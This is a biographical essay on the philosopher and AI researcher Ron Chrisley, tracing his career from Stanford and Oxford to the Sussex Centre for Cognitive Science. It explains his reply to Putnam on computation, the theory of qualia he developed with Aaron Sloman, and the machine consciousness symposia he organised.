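# Ron Chrisley: his career and work in cognitive science and artificial intelligence

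## Education, early research and the Centre for Cognitive Science at Sussex

Ron Chrisley is an American-born philosopher and artificial intelligence researcher who has spent most of his career at the University of Sussex in England. He became director of the Sussex Centre for Cognitive Science in 2003, and in December 2025 he was listed as Professor of Cognitive Science and AI on the *People* page of the university's AI research group. Readers are most likely to come across his name in the literature on whether a machine could be conscious, where he has written with the philosopher Aaron Sloman, or in more recent public discussion of AI.

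Cognitive science studies the mind, including animal and artificial minds, by combining the methods of psychology, linguistics, neuroscience, philosophy and AI. Research on machine consciousness tries to build artefacts that have features of consciousness, or to model those features in artefacts. Much of the debate in this field is about qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks to someone. The content of an experience or other mental state is non-conceptual if someone can be in that state without having the concepts used to describe what it represents. An infant reaching for a cup in some sense represents where the cup is, but may have no concept of a cup and surely has none of centimetres.

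### Stanford, Helsinki and Kyoto

Chrisley was 14 when his family moved to England. On the drive across the United States that began the journey, he wrote questions in a notebook, including one about qualia: whether the red he saw was the red that everyone else saw. He told the story to The Badger, the Sussex student newspaper, and in a 2019 podcast interview, Loka's *What Fascinates Ron Chrisley of Stanford University?*, where he conceded that such questions are "pretty cliche". He returned to the United States to finish school, took an introductory philosophy course at Cornell University, and then earned a BS at Stanford University in Symbolic Systems, which combines computer science with philosophy, linguistics and psychology.

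Chrisley had not gone to Stanford to study AI, and he had never heard the term "cognitive science". A friend, Avery Wang, gave him *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Douglas Hofstadter's book on logic, music and minds, and he started taking programming classes and finding work with the university's AI researchers. *Ron Chrisley*, a biography for the Applied Machine Learning Days conference, lists jobs as a programmer and research assistant in Stanford's Psychology Department and its Knowledge Systems Laboratory, at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, and at Xerox PARC, a research laboratory in Palo Alto.

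Some of these jobs were in symbolic AI. Programmers in that tradition interview an expert, write down what the expert knows as rules, and have a reasoning program apply them to new cases. Chrisley's example in the Loka interview was a doctor who diagnoses blood diseases. He worked on a tutoring program at Stanford and on expert systems for air traffic control at NASA Ames. It came to bother him that these programs were "spoon-fed" rules in which someone had already described the world using an educated adult's concepts. He thought that only a system that learned its own way of representing the world could be flexible or creative, a view he credits partly to Hofstadter and perhaps to Terry Winograd, one of his Stanford tutors.

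So he moved to neural networks, which adjust the strengths of many simple connections until they give the right outputs, forming their own internal representations in the process. People who worked this way in the 1980s called themselves connectionists. Chrisley modelled animal learning with networks at Stanford, and at Xerox PARC he used simple recurrent networks for robot navigation. These networks receive a copy of their previous state along with each new input, so a robot using one could in principle tell apart two identical-looking corridors by what it had passed on the way. AMLD places the PARC job in his undergraduate years, while Chrisley places it after his time abroad, and neither gives a date.

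Chrisley worked on speech recognition while abroad, which gave him first-hand experience of machine learning research that few philosophers have. He held a Fulbright scholarship at the Helsinki University of Technology in Finland and interned at ATR Laboratories in Japan (in Kyoto, according to Robohub's *Ron Chrisley*). His earliest listed publication, *Statistical pattern recognition with neural networks* (Kohonen, Barna and Chrisley, 1988), reported a set of benchmarking studies at a neural network conference in San Diego that July. Its Finnish first author, Teuvo Kohonen, was already a leading figure in the field.

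The study compared methods of learning to sort data into classes. One was back-propagation, which trains a layered network by passing its errors backwards and adjusting each connection according to how much it contributed to them. Another was learning vector quantization, which stores labelled reference points and gives each new input the label of the nearest one. Training moves a reference point towards examples it labels correctly and away from those it labels wrongly. The test data included classes that were overlapping multivariate Gaussians, which are bell-shaped clouds of points in several dimensions.

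Overlapping clouds of points make a good test because no method can classify every point correctly, and the lowest possible error rate can be calculated. For example, two equally common classes might be centred on the same point in a plane, one with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction and the other with a standard deviation of 2. The best possible rule assigns a point at distance *r* from the centre to the narrow class whenever 4·exp(−3*r*²/8) is greater than 1, which means inside a circle of radius about 1.92. This rule still mislabels about 16% of the narrow class and 37% of the wide one, or 26.4% overall. A network with a 27% error rate on such data is therefore close to the best possible, while a rate of 20% would suggest a fault in the test. Knowing the lowest possible error rate is especially useful here because one of the experimenters, Kohonen, invented learning vector quantization,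 one of the methods being compared.

### The question he took to Oxford

After this Chrisley could have stayed in engineering. Companies and institutes wanted the few people who understood neural networks, and he had job offers in Japan. He also had a place to study cognitive science at MIT under Michael Jordan, which would have involved a lot of machine learning. He instead followed Adrian Cussins, a philosopher he had known at Stanford, to the University of Oxford, where Cussins was returning to a fellowship.

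Neural networks led Chrisley to ask what representations a network develops on its own, and how to describe them if the network has not reached the conceptual mastery that people have. Saying that a navigating robot "represents a door on its left" credits it with a concept of a door, but saying only that certain units are active leaves out what the activity is about. In the Loka interview, he described the wider question as how the mind works "before you get to the level of adult human concepts", including in infants, animals and adults who are not being fully logical.

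Oxford was the natural place to study nonconceptual content. Philosophers connected with the university did most of the early work on it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content*. In 1988, Tim Crane based one of the early arguments on the waterfall illusion, in which a stationary object seems both to move and to stay still after someone has stared at a waterfall for a while. Crane argued that the content of this experience is contradictory and therefore cannot be conceptual, since conceptual contents must be consistent. D. H. Mellor disputed this the same year.

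Philosophers have since proposed non-conceptual content for perception, for processing below the level of the whole person, and for animals and infants that seem to lack concepts. Chrisley's question bears on all three, though a trained network is most obviously a case of processing below the level of the person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the plausibility of these proposals depends on what one takes a concept to be. If having a concept only means being able to sort things reliably, even the 1988 classifiers come close to having some, but much of mental life looks non-conceptual if it means being able to reason with the concept and give grounds for using it.

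Oxford awarded him a DPhil (doctorate) in philosophy in 1997. The biographies that record the degree do not give the thesis title, so his own description of the question is the best public guide to it. Some of his papers from those years also help a little. One is "Connectionism, cognitive maps and the development of objectivity", which a bibliography of his work lists under 1993. A cognitive map is an internal record of the layout of a place, and objectivity here is the capacity to represent that place as existing independently of one's own path through it. The title suggests that the paper connects the PARC robots with the question he studied at Oxford.

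The next year he published "Why everything doesn't realize every computation", which argues against Hilary Putnam's claim that any ordinary physical object carries out any computation, if described ingeniously enough. If Putnam was right, calling the mind a computer would tell us nothing, since a rock would be one too, so anyone who hopes to explain minds by the programs they run needs an answer to his argument.

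### Margaret Boden and the two bodies called COGS

As a postgraduate, Chrisley read a paper by the philosopher Andy Clark, noticed the Sussex affiliation, and decided that he wanted to do what Clark was doing. In 1992, five years before his doctorate, he became a lecturer in philosophy in Clark's old department at Sussex, the School of Cognitive and Computing Sciences. He acknowledges the support of Margaret Boden and, later, the help of Aaron Sloman.

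The School and the Centre for Cognitive Science that Chrisley later directed share the name COGS. The School was a full division of the university, with its own lecturers, degrees and dean, while the Centre is a network of people whose posts are mostly in other departments. People at Sussex have conflated the two. Bealing (2014), in *Sussex AI expert recalls her 'light bulb moment' for Radio 4*, described the School as "now" the Centre, and Chrisley told Loka that the job he applied for in the 1990s was at a research centre.

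The School grew out of a teaching programme. According to the University of Sussex's *Coevolution of Biological and Computational Sciences at Sussex*, four people founded the programme in 1974: the computer vision researcher Max Clowes, the philosopher Aaron Sloman, the psychologist Alistair Chalmers, and Boden, whose work lay between philosophy and psychology. Boden had joined Sussex as a philosophy lecturer in 1965. The university's newsletter *Can we make the legal system accessible for all?* credits the programme with making Sussex the first university in the world to offer degrees combining philosophy, psychology and computer science. The university has an interest in making this claim, though the date is certainly early.

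Around 1987 Boden turned the small programme into the School and became its first Dean. Her colleagues describe the place in the Cognitive Science Society's *Remembering Margaret A. Boden*. Clark got his post in 1984 on condition that he learn to program, because programming was the group's common language. Philosophers, linguists, psychologists and computer scientists met in a "debugging room" to study printouts. Steve Torrance, who taught AI there in the mid-1980s, recalled that Boden and Sloman had to persuade the university that it needed more than an ordinary computer science department. Boden insisted on the plural "Sciences" in the School's name and on purple for its official paperwork. These tributes were written after her death and are naturally generous, but several people who arrived at different times independently describe her as the one who got the School built.

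Chrisley, a connectionist, joined when the School still taught a master's degree in Knowledge Based Systems, the engineering of rule-based programs that he had given up at Stanford. The neuroscientist Anil Seth first came to Sussex as a student on that course. In *From COGS to Consciousness*, he remembered it as in the middle of an important transition. He was frustrated by how little psychology and neuroscience then offered on consciousness.

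The School no longer exists. The University of Sussex's *Unit-level environment template (REF5b)*, part of its submission to the 2021 national research assessment, presents the Department of Informatics as continuing the School's research. The Centre kept the School's initials and its interdisciplinary approach. Mapping the Arts and Humanities' *Centre for Cognitive Science (COGS)*, an entry in a directory of British research bodies, dates the Centre's foundation to 2003. Chrisley became director that year, after two years on a research fellowship at the University of Birmingham, so he was apparently the Centre's first director.

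Boden stayed on at Sussex as a research professor and remained an influence on him. In her best-known theory, she argued that the most radical kind of creativity changes the rules that define a space of possibilities, allowing ideas that could not have occurred under the old rules. Mike Sharples, a former Sussex colleague of hers, stresses that symbolic AI programs gave her a way to embody and test such processes. Chrisley accepts the theory but, in keeping with his earlier complaint about spoon-feeding, thinks that machine learning illustrates it best. A system that has learned its own way of representing the world can switch to another when a problem demands it, which is harder for a system whose programmer supplied a fixed scheme.

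Margaret Boden died on 18 July 2025, aged 88. Sussex held an annual lecture in her name on 29 April 2026. Kossowska (2026), in *Margaret Boden Annual Lecture in Interdisciplinary AI*, reported that Chrisley spoke about Boden's life and work before Lourdes Agapito of University College London gave a talk on teaching computers to see in three dimensions. Two months later the Centre held a day-long event in Boden's honour. The programme in the University of Sussex's *Celebrating Margaret Boden* lists Chrisley on the closing panel about her legacy, with Clark, Seth, Joanna Bryson and Pasha Parpia.

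### Running the Centre and teaching

The Centre's director controls few resources, and the Centre gives out no funding. It runs a weekly research seminar, open lectures in the autumn and an occasional symposium. It also supports degrees taught by other parts of the university and encourages new research groups that cut across departments. The director's job is mostly to bring together people who would not otherwise meet. In *Become a member*, Chrisley invites anyone at the university who is interested in the subject to join, whatever their department. He asks members to be generally willing to take part, such as by giving a talk, entertaining a visiting speaker or coming to the seminars. He handled suggestions about the Centre himself, along with requests from research groups that wanted a link on its website. An administrator, Simon Bowes, looked after membership.

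The University of Sussex's *People and contacts* page puts the Centre's membership at over 300, including former staff and outside collaborators. The university's older *Faculty* page lists a psychiatrist, a specialist in insect navigation and a lecturer in popular music, among others. Membership takes so little effort that the number reflects goodwill more than joint research. The seminars are better evidence that the Centre is active. The autumn 2026 programme includes talks on whether people need new rights to protect their minds from neurotechnology and on AI as a tool for building theories of the mind.

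Chrisley argues that the mind is too hard a problem for any single method, and that researchers in one discipline need to hear the results of the others. He calls himself a philosopher who can contribute to other fields. One example, cited in The Badger, is an experiment he published with psychologists on whether people can link sights and sounds that they do not consciously perceive. The participants behaved differently after different pairings, which suggests that they had learned something. Chrisley said he contributed the theory, not the laboratory work.

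The University of Sussex's *Prospective students* page describes an interdisciplinary programme in cognitive science, connected with the Centre, that forms part of several undergraduate degrees. First-year students learn the main theories, with particular attention to whether computation and representation can explain how a mind fits into the natural world. In the second and third years they approach cognition through linguistics, philosophy, psychology or AI, so a student may write a philosophical critique of a psychological theory or a program that processes language. Chrisley was the contact for general enquiries.

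While he was a Reader in Philosophy, Chrisley led the PAICS (Philosophy of AI and Cognitive Science) laboratory in the School of Engineering and Informatics. He was also on the faculty of the university's Sackler Centre for Consciousness Science. In autumn 2011 the Centre held open lectures on the history of the field. The AI ethicist Blay Whitby covered the idea of the mind as a machine and the era of symbolic AI, and Chrisley followed with "The Rise of Connectionism", about a period he had worked in himself. He has also taught local schoolchildren with programmable robots, partly to show them that a robot is only as good as its program.

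### From lecturer to professor

The record of Chrisley's promotions is incomplete. He was a lecturer in 1992, and his home page, *Ron Chrisley*, as it stood on 5 November 2003, listed him as Reader in Philosophy and director of the Centre. Reader is one step below professor in the British system, and he kept that title for a long time.

Chrisley became a Professor by December 2025. The promotion may have come that same year, because the University of Sussex's *AI Research Group* page still called him "Dr Chrisley" in March 2025. This is weak evidence, since the same page calls his colleague Julie Weeds "Prof." in one paragraph and "Dr" in another.

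Chrisley's new chair is in Cognitive Science and AI, not philosophy, and the interests Sussex lists for him have also changed. The older *Faculty* page placed him under philosophy, with interests including animal cognition, embodiment, and concepts and non-conceptual content. The December 2025 list includes machine learning for creativity, machine consciousness, and the ethics and governance of AI, and omits non-conceptual content. Some of the difference must come from the setting, since the newer list belongs to an AI group, but his priorities have also changed since Oxford.

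It is unclear whether he still directs the Centre. Its page for prospective students listed him as director in January 2026, and his signed invitation to new members was still online in July. Neither text is dated, and such pages often stay online after they are out of date. The University of Sussex's *Seminars* page for autumn 2026 lists no director and gives Bowes as the contact for all queries.

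## The theory of consciousness developed with Aaron Sloman

From 2001 to 2003, just before he became director of the Centre for Cognitive Science, Chrisley held a Leverhulme research fellowship at the University of Birmingham, working with Aaron Sloman. Sloman studied mathematics and physics in Cape Town, then wrote an Oxford doctorate defending Kant's view of mathematical knowledge. He learned about AI in 1969 from Max Clowes, with whom he later helped found the Sussex teaching programme. He came to think that philosophers could test their ideas about the mind by building working parts of a mind, and in *The Computer Revolution in Philosophy*, Sloman (1978) stressed the importance of a mind's overall design. He left his chair at Sussex for one at Birmingham in 1991, the year before Chrisley arrived at Sussex.

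Chrisley and Sloman are functionalists, meaning that they define mental states by their role in a system rather than by their physical makeup. On this view, pain is roughly whatever state results from injury and leads to wincing, complaining and avoiding the cause. Their version, virtual machine functionalism, relies on virtual machines, which are running systems, such as chess programs, described by their information processing. When a chess program registers a threat to its queen, that state causes it to move the queen, although a technician who examined the chips would find only voltages. The theory holds that qualia are properties of those virtual machine states that give rise to talk and thought about qualia.

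### The 1994 reply to Putnam

The theory assumes that there is a fact about which virtual machines an object is running. Putnam's claim about computation contradicts this assumption. He argued for the claim in 1988 using finite automata, which are abstract machines with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them.

Suppose an automaton alternates between two states, A and B. A rock can be described as doing the same over seven minutes. Outside forces keep changing the rock's exact physical condition, so it passes through one range of conditions, *s*₁, in the first minute, another, *s*₂, in the second, and so on. If A is defined as "*s*₁ or *s*₃ or *s*₅ or *s*₇" and B as "*s*₂ or *s*₄ or *s*₆", the rock goes through the sequence ABABABA, just as the automaton does. Other definitions would give any other sequence.

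Chrisley replied in *Why Everything Doesn't Realize Every Computation* (1994). He had read an early version to the Sussex philosophy society in 1990, two years before he got a job at Sussex. He pointed out that Putnam's definitions work only in hindsight. People can use a real program to predict what a machine will do next, but they can't use Putnam's definitions to predict whether the rock will be in A or B in the eighth minute, because its condition then will count as neither until someone extends the list.

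Putnam accepted that each state has to cause the next one, but he used a very weak notion of causation. In his example, a man drops a stone on a glass and his face twitches at the same moment. If physics allowed only two histories, one with both events and one with neither, someone who knew all the physics could predict the broken glass from the twitch as easily as from the stone. Putnam's notion therefore doesn't distinguish the two. Chrisley answered that making this distinction is the whole point of a notion of causation. At most, he thought, Putnam had shown that people who see causes everywhere will also see computation everywhere.

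Putnam's argument also required that the rock never be in the same condition twice, since otherwise one condition might count as both A and B. He argued that signals from natural "clocks", such as radioactive decay or the gravity of the planets, leave a different trace on an object at every moment. Chrisley doubted this because signals can fade or cancel out, and a simple switch that flips at each identical pulse has only two states.

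Inputs and outputs create a further difficulty. If an output must be a character on a video display, Chrisley's office wall does not produce it, because changing the wall's state does not affect the display. Putnam conceded that such requirements rule out many objects, but held that any two systems with the same inputs and outputs still realize the same automaton. Chrisley compared a program that calculates spacecraft trajectories with a table of three stored answers, which matches the program on those three questions but differs on a fourth.

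In one of his examples, someone claims that a steel ball is running Mycin, an expert system for diagnosing blood infections. The person could make the claim work with an elaborate enough key for translating states of the ball into states of Mycin, but the key might take up a thousand times more disk space than Mycin itself. In that case the person with the key would be running the program, and the ball would contribute nothing.

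Much of the reply depends on a common-sense notion of causation, and Chrisley admitted that a full account of it might take a long time. In the same issue of the journal, Chalmers (1994), in *On implementing a computation*, offered a more exact condition, that the causal structure of the object must mirror the formal structure of the computation. Schweizer has since defended the simpler view that a mapping between physical and computational states is enough, because the mathematical theory of computation requires nothing more. Chrisley had granted that his conditions go beyond that theory, but he thought cognitive science needed them.

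If Putnam were right, virtual machine functionalism would face two serious problems. First, a rock would run every virtual machine, including those with qualia, and would have every possible experience at once. Second, according to the theory, certain virtual machine states cause people to talk about qualia, but a state that exists only in an observer's list of definitions cannot cause anyone to say anything. Chrisley's fallback in 1994 was that describing something as a computer could be useful even if the description fitted everything. That may justify calling a laptop a computer, but it does not solve the second problem, since a useful description does not cause speech either.

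### "Virtual Machines and Consciousness"

Sloman and Chrisley set out their theory in "Virtual Machines and Consciousness", a 60-page paper published in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* in 2003. They proposed asking what sort of design would lead a system to become puzzled about its own experience, and then checking whether the answer cleared up the puzzle.

The design they proposed for the human mind has three layers. A reactive layer responds directly to events, as when a hand jerks away from a flame. A deliberative layer considers what might happen and compares plans. A meta-management layer monitors and evaluates the rest of the system and sometimes redirects it. Sloman has said this last layer is useful when a plan that once worked fails, because it helps to remember the reasoning behind the plan and look for a difference that went unnoticed.

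Meta-management can also monitor perception. A visual system builds many intermediate data structures between receiving light and judging that there is a tree outside. Chrisley and Sloman (2016) restated the theory in *Functionalism, revisionism, and qualia* and noted that some systems can attend to some of these structures. For example, someone who gently wiggles a lower eyelid with a finger while looking at a tree sees movement, but can tell that the tree has not moved. Art school can teach people to notice more of these structures. Many remain inaccessible because the system overwrites them too quickly or uses them only for the fast control of movement.

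Sloman and Chrisley distinguished two kinds of concept that apply to the states of a system that monitors itself. Architecture-based concepts are those used by a theorist who knows how the system works, and anyone can learn them. The system develops architecture-driven concepts for itself by sorting what its internal monitors detect.

For example, suppose two robots, A and B, each look at tomatoes and leaves. Partway through visual processing, the robot stores a pair of numbers in memory for each object, and a monitor passes the pair to a classifier. The classifier has two reference points, and each pair moves the nearer point slightly towards it. This method resembles Kohonen's learning vector quantization, but the classifier is not given correct labels.

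After many tomatoes and leaves, A's reference points settle at (0.8, 0.2) for label 1 and (0.3, 0.7) for label 2. A tomato that produces the pair (0.78, 0.25) gets label 1. B happens to store its two numbers in the opposite order, so its points settle at (0.2, 0.8) and (0.7, 0.3). The same tomato produces (0.25, 0.78) in B and also gets label 1.

An engineer might try to find out whether A's label 1 is the same as B's by copying A's pair into B's classifier. The pair would come out as label 2, B's label for leaves, but this only shows that B stores its numbers differently. Rewiring B would not answer the question either. Even if the robots had identical parts and histories, A's label would still get its whole meaning from A's process of sorting its own states, and A's monitors never detect a state of B. A could sensibly wonder whether B has a state that relates to B's label as A's state relates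 to A's label, but not whether B has a state of A's own type 1.

Colour words do not have this problem, because "red" refers to tomatoes and other things that everyone can see, whereas the internal labels refer to nothing outside the robot. If A could talk, it might well say that its experience of tomatoes has a quality that it cannot describe and that nobody else could share. It would be right that its way of thinking about the state is private, but the state itself is not, because an engineer with the right debugging tools could inspect it.

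Sloman and Chrisley concluded that some questions about whether two people have the same qualia are grammatical but incoherent. They compared these questions to asking whether two places are the same when each belongs to a frame of reference moving relative to the other. At 14, Chrisley had written in his notebook the question of whether his red was everyone else's red. On this theory, that question has no answer if he meant red as he thought of it from the inside.

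The philosopher Pete Mandik, criticising a view similar to Chrisley and Sloman's, argued that two people's experiences should not differ merely because they are different people, and that exact physical and experiential duplicates could each know what it is like to be the other. Chrisley and Sloman replied that the duplicates could not know this in their sense, and that the idea of an experiential duplicate makes no sense. A critic can also accept their account of the robots' labels and still ask whether the robots feel anything. The example explains why a machine would talk about private, indescribable qualities, but it takes a further argument to show that the robots' states are what people mean by "qualia".

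### Do qualia exist?

Philosophers who believe in qualia often say that they are intrinsic (an experience has them regardless of its relations to anything else), ineffable (nobody can fully put them into words), private (only the person having the experience has access to them) and immediate (that person knows them directly). The argument in the 2016 paper starts from the premise that nothing has all four properties. Daniel Dennett had argued for this premise in 1988 and concluded that qualia do not exist.

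Chrisley and Sloman accepted the premise but denied that the conclusion follows. It would follow if "qualia" meant "things with all four properties", but they proposed that the word refers to whatever virtual machine states cause and regulate our use of it. This is a causal theory of reference, of the kind Saul Kripke made famous. People in the ancient world had false beliefs about gold, but they were still talking about gold, because gold was what they were dealing with when they used the word. In the same way, people could be talking about real states of their minds while being wrong about what those states are like. Chrisley and Sloman called this position revisionism.

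An obvious objection is that a theory of virtual machine states is not about qualia at all, if "qualia" just means private, ineffable qualities. Sloman and Chrisley answered that this confuses meaning with reference. Two people can have different concepts of the same thing, and revising a concept changes the subject only if the new concept refers to something different.

The reply could also be used to argue that witches, mermaids and phlogiston (the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off) exist, since something causes people to talk about them too. Chrisley and Sloman therefore added the condition that the causes of talk about qualia must be unified enough to count as one kind of thing, which the causes of talk about witches are not. They pointed to work by Adrian Cussins, the philosopher whom Chrisley had followed to Oxford, for an account of what "unified enough" might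 mean.

This condition makes the existence of qualia partly an empirical question. Chrisley and Sloman were confident that virtual machine states of the right kind could be what "qualia" refers to. But they considered it only a hypothesis that humans and some animals have such states, and they expected to end up agreeing with Dennett if it proved false. They noted that even if humans lacked the right states, engineers might still build robots that had them, and some of those robots might wrongly insist that only biological creatures have qualia.

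I find the condition reasonable, but it carries a lot of weight.

Chrisley and Sloman gave no test for how unified the causes must be, so two researchers could agree on every detail of how the brain produces talk about qualia and still disagree about whether qualia exist.

Keith Frankish defends what he calls illusionism, the view that phenomenal consciousness, the felt side of experience, does not exist and that the task is to explain why it seems to. Chrisley and Sloman thought the name suited their own view better. In an illusion, someone sees a real object that is not as it looks, while in a hallucination there is no object, so they suggested "hallucinationism" as a name for Frankish's view. Frankish classes views like theirs as "weak illusionism".

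Revisionists and Frankish's side can respond differently to the objection that consciousness cannot be a hallucination because only a conscious being could have one. The objection is difficult for anyone who denies qualia and also thinks that having them is the same as there being something it is like to be you. Revisionists can say that there is something it is like, and that people are wrong only about some of its properties. Chrisley and Sloman acknowledged that Frankish's side can avoid the difficulty by rejecting the link between qualia and what it is like.

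Gilbert Harman's view was closer to Chrisley and Sloman's, since he was a functionalist who kept qualia but revised the usual idea of them. He held that qualia are the intrinsic features that give an experience its content, but that we are never aware of them. He predicted that someone who looks at a tree and tries to attend to the experience will find only features of the tree. Chrisley and Sloman were not persuaded, because someone looking at a computer monitor can notice that the area of greatest legible detail follows their gaze, and nobody takes that for a feature of the monitor. They therefore allowed that introspection can be an experience of another experience.

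If introspecting replaces the original experience, nothing seems to be left to introspect. Chrisley and Sloman offered several possible solutions. People can see a star that no longer exists, so perhaps the object of an experience can be in the past. Virtual machines can also be in several states at once, some nested inside others, so both experiences might occur together. Or introspection might draw on whatever in the system would produce the experience, much as a web browser's code remains on a disk when the browser is not running. They presented their account as an alternative for functionalists who disagree with Harman, and did not claim to have refuted him.

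Chrisley and Sloman also disagreed with Harman about the inverted spectrum, in which things that look red to one person look green to another although both function identically. Harman accepted the challenge and argued that a difference in how things look would bring a difference in belief, and so in function. Chrisley and Sloman thought the challenge itself was partly confused, for the reason the robots illustrate. In 2020 Chrisley returned to the knowledge argument, which raises the same puzzles with the case of a scientist who knows all the physical facts about colour but has never seen red.

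According to a footnote in the 2016 paper, Sloman "played a leading role" in developing the original theory, and the later paper is mainly Chrisley's work. The order of the names fits this, with Sloman first in 2003 and Chrisley first in 2016. Chrisley's contribution to the original is less clear, though its treatment of how a system conceives of its own states is close to the question he took to Oxford. The two also wrote about biologically inspired robots in *More things than are dreamt of in your biology* (Sloman and Chrisley, 2005). The AI scientist Drew McDermott explicitly adopted their account of qualia in 2007.

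### Open Philanthropy and moral concern

The theory also reached Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation (since renamed) that had a practical reason to care which beings are conscious, because it wanted to know which kinds deserve moral concern. Its researcher Luke Muehlhauser interviewed Sloman. Open Philanthropy's notes, *A conversation with Professor Aaron Sloman, July 3, 2016* (2016), refer readers to Sloman's web page on virtual machine functionalism, and the organisation's website hosts a copy of the 2016 paper.

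In the interview, Sloman criticised global workspace theory, which says that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available to its processes. He thought the theory did not allow for someone having an experience while also noticing features of it, which his and Chrisley's account of introspection needs to allow.

Muehlhauser (2017) did not adopt their theory or any other. In *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, he concluded that no theory he had seen was satisfying, and he judged which animals are conscious mainly by other means. But his starting assumptions were close to theirs. He was a functionalist who thought that consciousness is real but lacks some of the features it seems to have, such as intrinsic properties that no functional account could capture. He compared this to the blind spot in each eye, where the task is to explain why vision seems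 continuous when it is not. He called this view illusionism, but in Chrisley and Sloman's terms it is revisionism.

He complained that existing theories do not predict the specific features of experience in enough detail. His example was Michael Tye's theory, but the complaint also applies to virtual machine functionalism. Chrisley and Sloman described their account as an outline that would fully explain qualia only once someone had worked it out in much more depth. Sloman told Muehlhauser that he knew of nobody else trying to specify the mechanisms of human consciousness the way he was, and that huge gaps remained in what researchers understood and could model.

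## The AISB symposia and the robot studies with Joel Parthemore

Sloman and Chrisley had described the kind of machine that might have qualia, but had not built one. From 2005, Chrisley helped to organise meetings for people who were trying to build such machines, or at least parts of them. The meetings took place at conventions of the Society for the Study of Artificial Intelligence and Simulation of Behaviour (AISB), a British learned society founded in 1964. His co-organisers were Rob Clowes and Steve Torrance, both of the Centre for Cognitive Science. Clowes works on inner speech, which he thinks helps people to organise their experience and direct their attention. Torrance, Boden's former colleague, also had a post at Middlesex University.

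### The symposia

The first symposium, one of ten at that year's convention, took place on 12 and 13 April 2005 at the University of Hertfordshire. The organisers called it "Next Generation Approaches to Machine Consciousness", though they admitted that nobody agreed on what the first generation had been. Researchers had already held at least six meetings on the subject since 2001.

AISB's *Proceedings of the Symposium on Next Generation Approaches to Machine Consciousness* (2005) contains fourteen papers. Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London presented a design for a robot that rehearses possible actions internally before choosing one. Antonio Chella and colleagues described Cicerobot, a robot museum guide that plans its movements by imagining their results. Tatsuya Nomura and colleagues considered how people in therapy might respond to machines that seem conscious, and David Calverley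 asked how to decide the legal status of a conscious machine.

A second symposium followed in Bristol in 2006, and the three organisers then edited a special issue of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* on machine consciousness, published in 2007. While they were preparing it, Chella and Riccardo Manzotti published a book, *Artificial Consciousness*. The editors asked the issue's contributors to review the book's fifteen chapters. Eight volunteered, as did Uziel Awret, who was not a contributor. The special issue was too long to include their review, so *Assessing Artificial Consciousness* (Aleksander, Awret and colleagues, 2008) appeared a year later.

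Each chapter had a single, unidentified reviewer, so we cannot tell which opinions are Chrisley's. Two of the nine reviewers, Igor Aleksander and Tom Ziemke, had also written for the book, but the reviews still criticise its chapters. Chella's chapter described Cicerobot as having a "conscious perception loop", and the reviewer saw no reason to call it more than a perception loop. The reviewer of John Taylor's model of attention was warmer, but asked why a complex thermostat could not implement the model.

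The last chapter reviewed, by Peter Farleigh, bears directly on Chrisley's functionalism. Farleigh imagined a brain in which someone has cut every connection between neurons, but external stimulators make each neuron fire exactly when it would have otherwise. He asked whether this brain would have the same experiences, and thought that functionalists would struggle with either answer. Chrisley's 1994 reply to Putnam suggests that he could answer that the brain has stopped running its old virtual machine because its neurons no longer cause one another to fire, however well the stimulators reproduce the pattern. A drawback of this answer is that the brain's owner might lose all experience while continuing to behave normally.

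The three organised another two-day symposium for the AISB convention at York in April 2011, by which time Clowes was at the Universidade Nova in Lisbon. The call for papers, Conscious Robots' *Machine Consciousness 2011* (2010), invited work on how machines might model themselves, the integration of information, ethics, and how much models of consciousness explain. It favoured submissions based on implemented models. The scientific committee of nineteen included Aleksander, Shanahan and the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger. *Impressions and Links* (2011), one attendee's account, reports Aleksander saying that "computer memory" had once made people as uncomfortable as "machine consciousness" did now, and that in the 1960s and 1970s anyone who wanted a grant wrote "computer storage" instead.

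As far as is known, Chrisley's role in AISB has been to organise symposia. His later co-author Joel Parthemore has been the society's secretary since December 2023. The society's convention took place in Sussex on 1 and 2 July 2026, according to AISB (2026). The programme for the 2026 AICE Symposium, a meeting on AI consciousness and ethics chaired by Torrance, lists Chrisley for a round table with Shanahan and Chella. Both had contributed to the first symposium 21 years earlier.

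### Modelling consciousness and creating it

*Next-generation approaches to machine consciousness*, a survey of the field by Chrisley, Clowes and Torrance, opens the 2005 proceedings. They separated two aims, adapting the philosopher John Searle's distinction for AI in general. Weak machine consciousness models conscious states in an artificial system without trying to make the system conscious, much as a program can model a storm without producing one. Strong machine consciousness tries to create a system that has experiences of its own.

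Some philosophers oppose the strong aim because they think no physical account of consciousness can succeed, which makes it hard to see how engineers could build it. Others think consciousness is physical but define it in such biological terms that a robot could never have it. Chrisley and his co-authors answered both with what people in the field called the "engineering" approach. An engineer can set aside whether a machine is really conscious and aim for a machine that does the kinds of things that require consciousness when a human does them. The survey lists features that might count towards this goal, including emotion, attention, imagination, and the machine's ability to represent its own states and its belief that it is conscious.

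This gives researchers something to work on but doesn't resolve the original doubt. In *Progress in machine consciousness*, Gamez (2008) pointed out that a large lookup table could generate the outward behaviour associated with consciousness. Several items on the survey's list concern a system's internal workings, which would rule out a simple table, but a sceptic can still ask whether a machine with every item feels anything.

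Chrisley and his co-authors took a more ambitious reply from his work with Sloman. Many doubts about machine consciousness rest on the idea of a zombie, a being that functions exactly as a conscious person does but has no experience. They suggested that zombies may seem possible only because our concept of consciousness is still immature. After building and living with machines that have the listed features, people might develop a better concept and see that such a machine could not lack awareness.

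A concept can change for bad reasons as well as good ones, which is a problem for Chrisley's argument. The survey noted that Nomura's group applied the term "machine consciousness" to any system whose users think it has the characteristics of a conscious being, however naive the users are. Even a simple chatbot might qualify under that usage. If people stopped believing in zombies only because they had got used to talkative machines, they would have learned nothing about consciousness. The argument therefore works only if the change comes from understanding how the machines work, which is how he and Sloman had tried to explain the puzzles about qualia.

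Torrance, one of the organisers, argued in *Thin Phenomenality and Machine Consciousness* that researchers were marginalising felt experience because they shared a "thin" conception of it with their critics. The thin conception treats experience as separable from everything else about a creature. He preferred a "thick" conception that ties experience to having a living body that continually maintains itself. This may make the puzzle of zombies less pressing, but it also implies that conscious robots would be harder to build, since present robots do not maintain themselves as organisms do.

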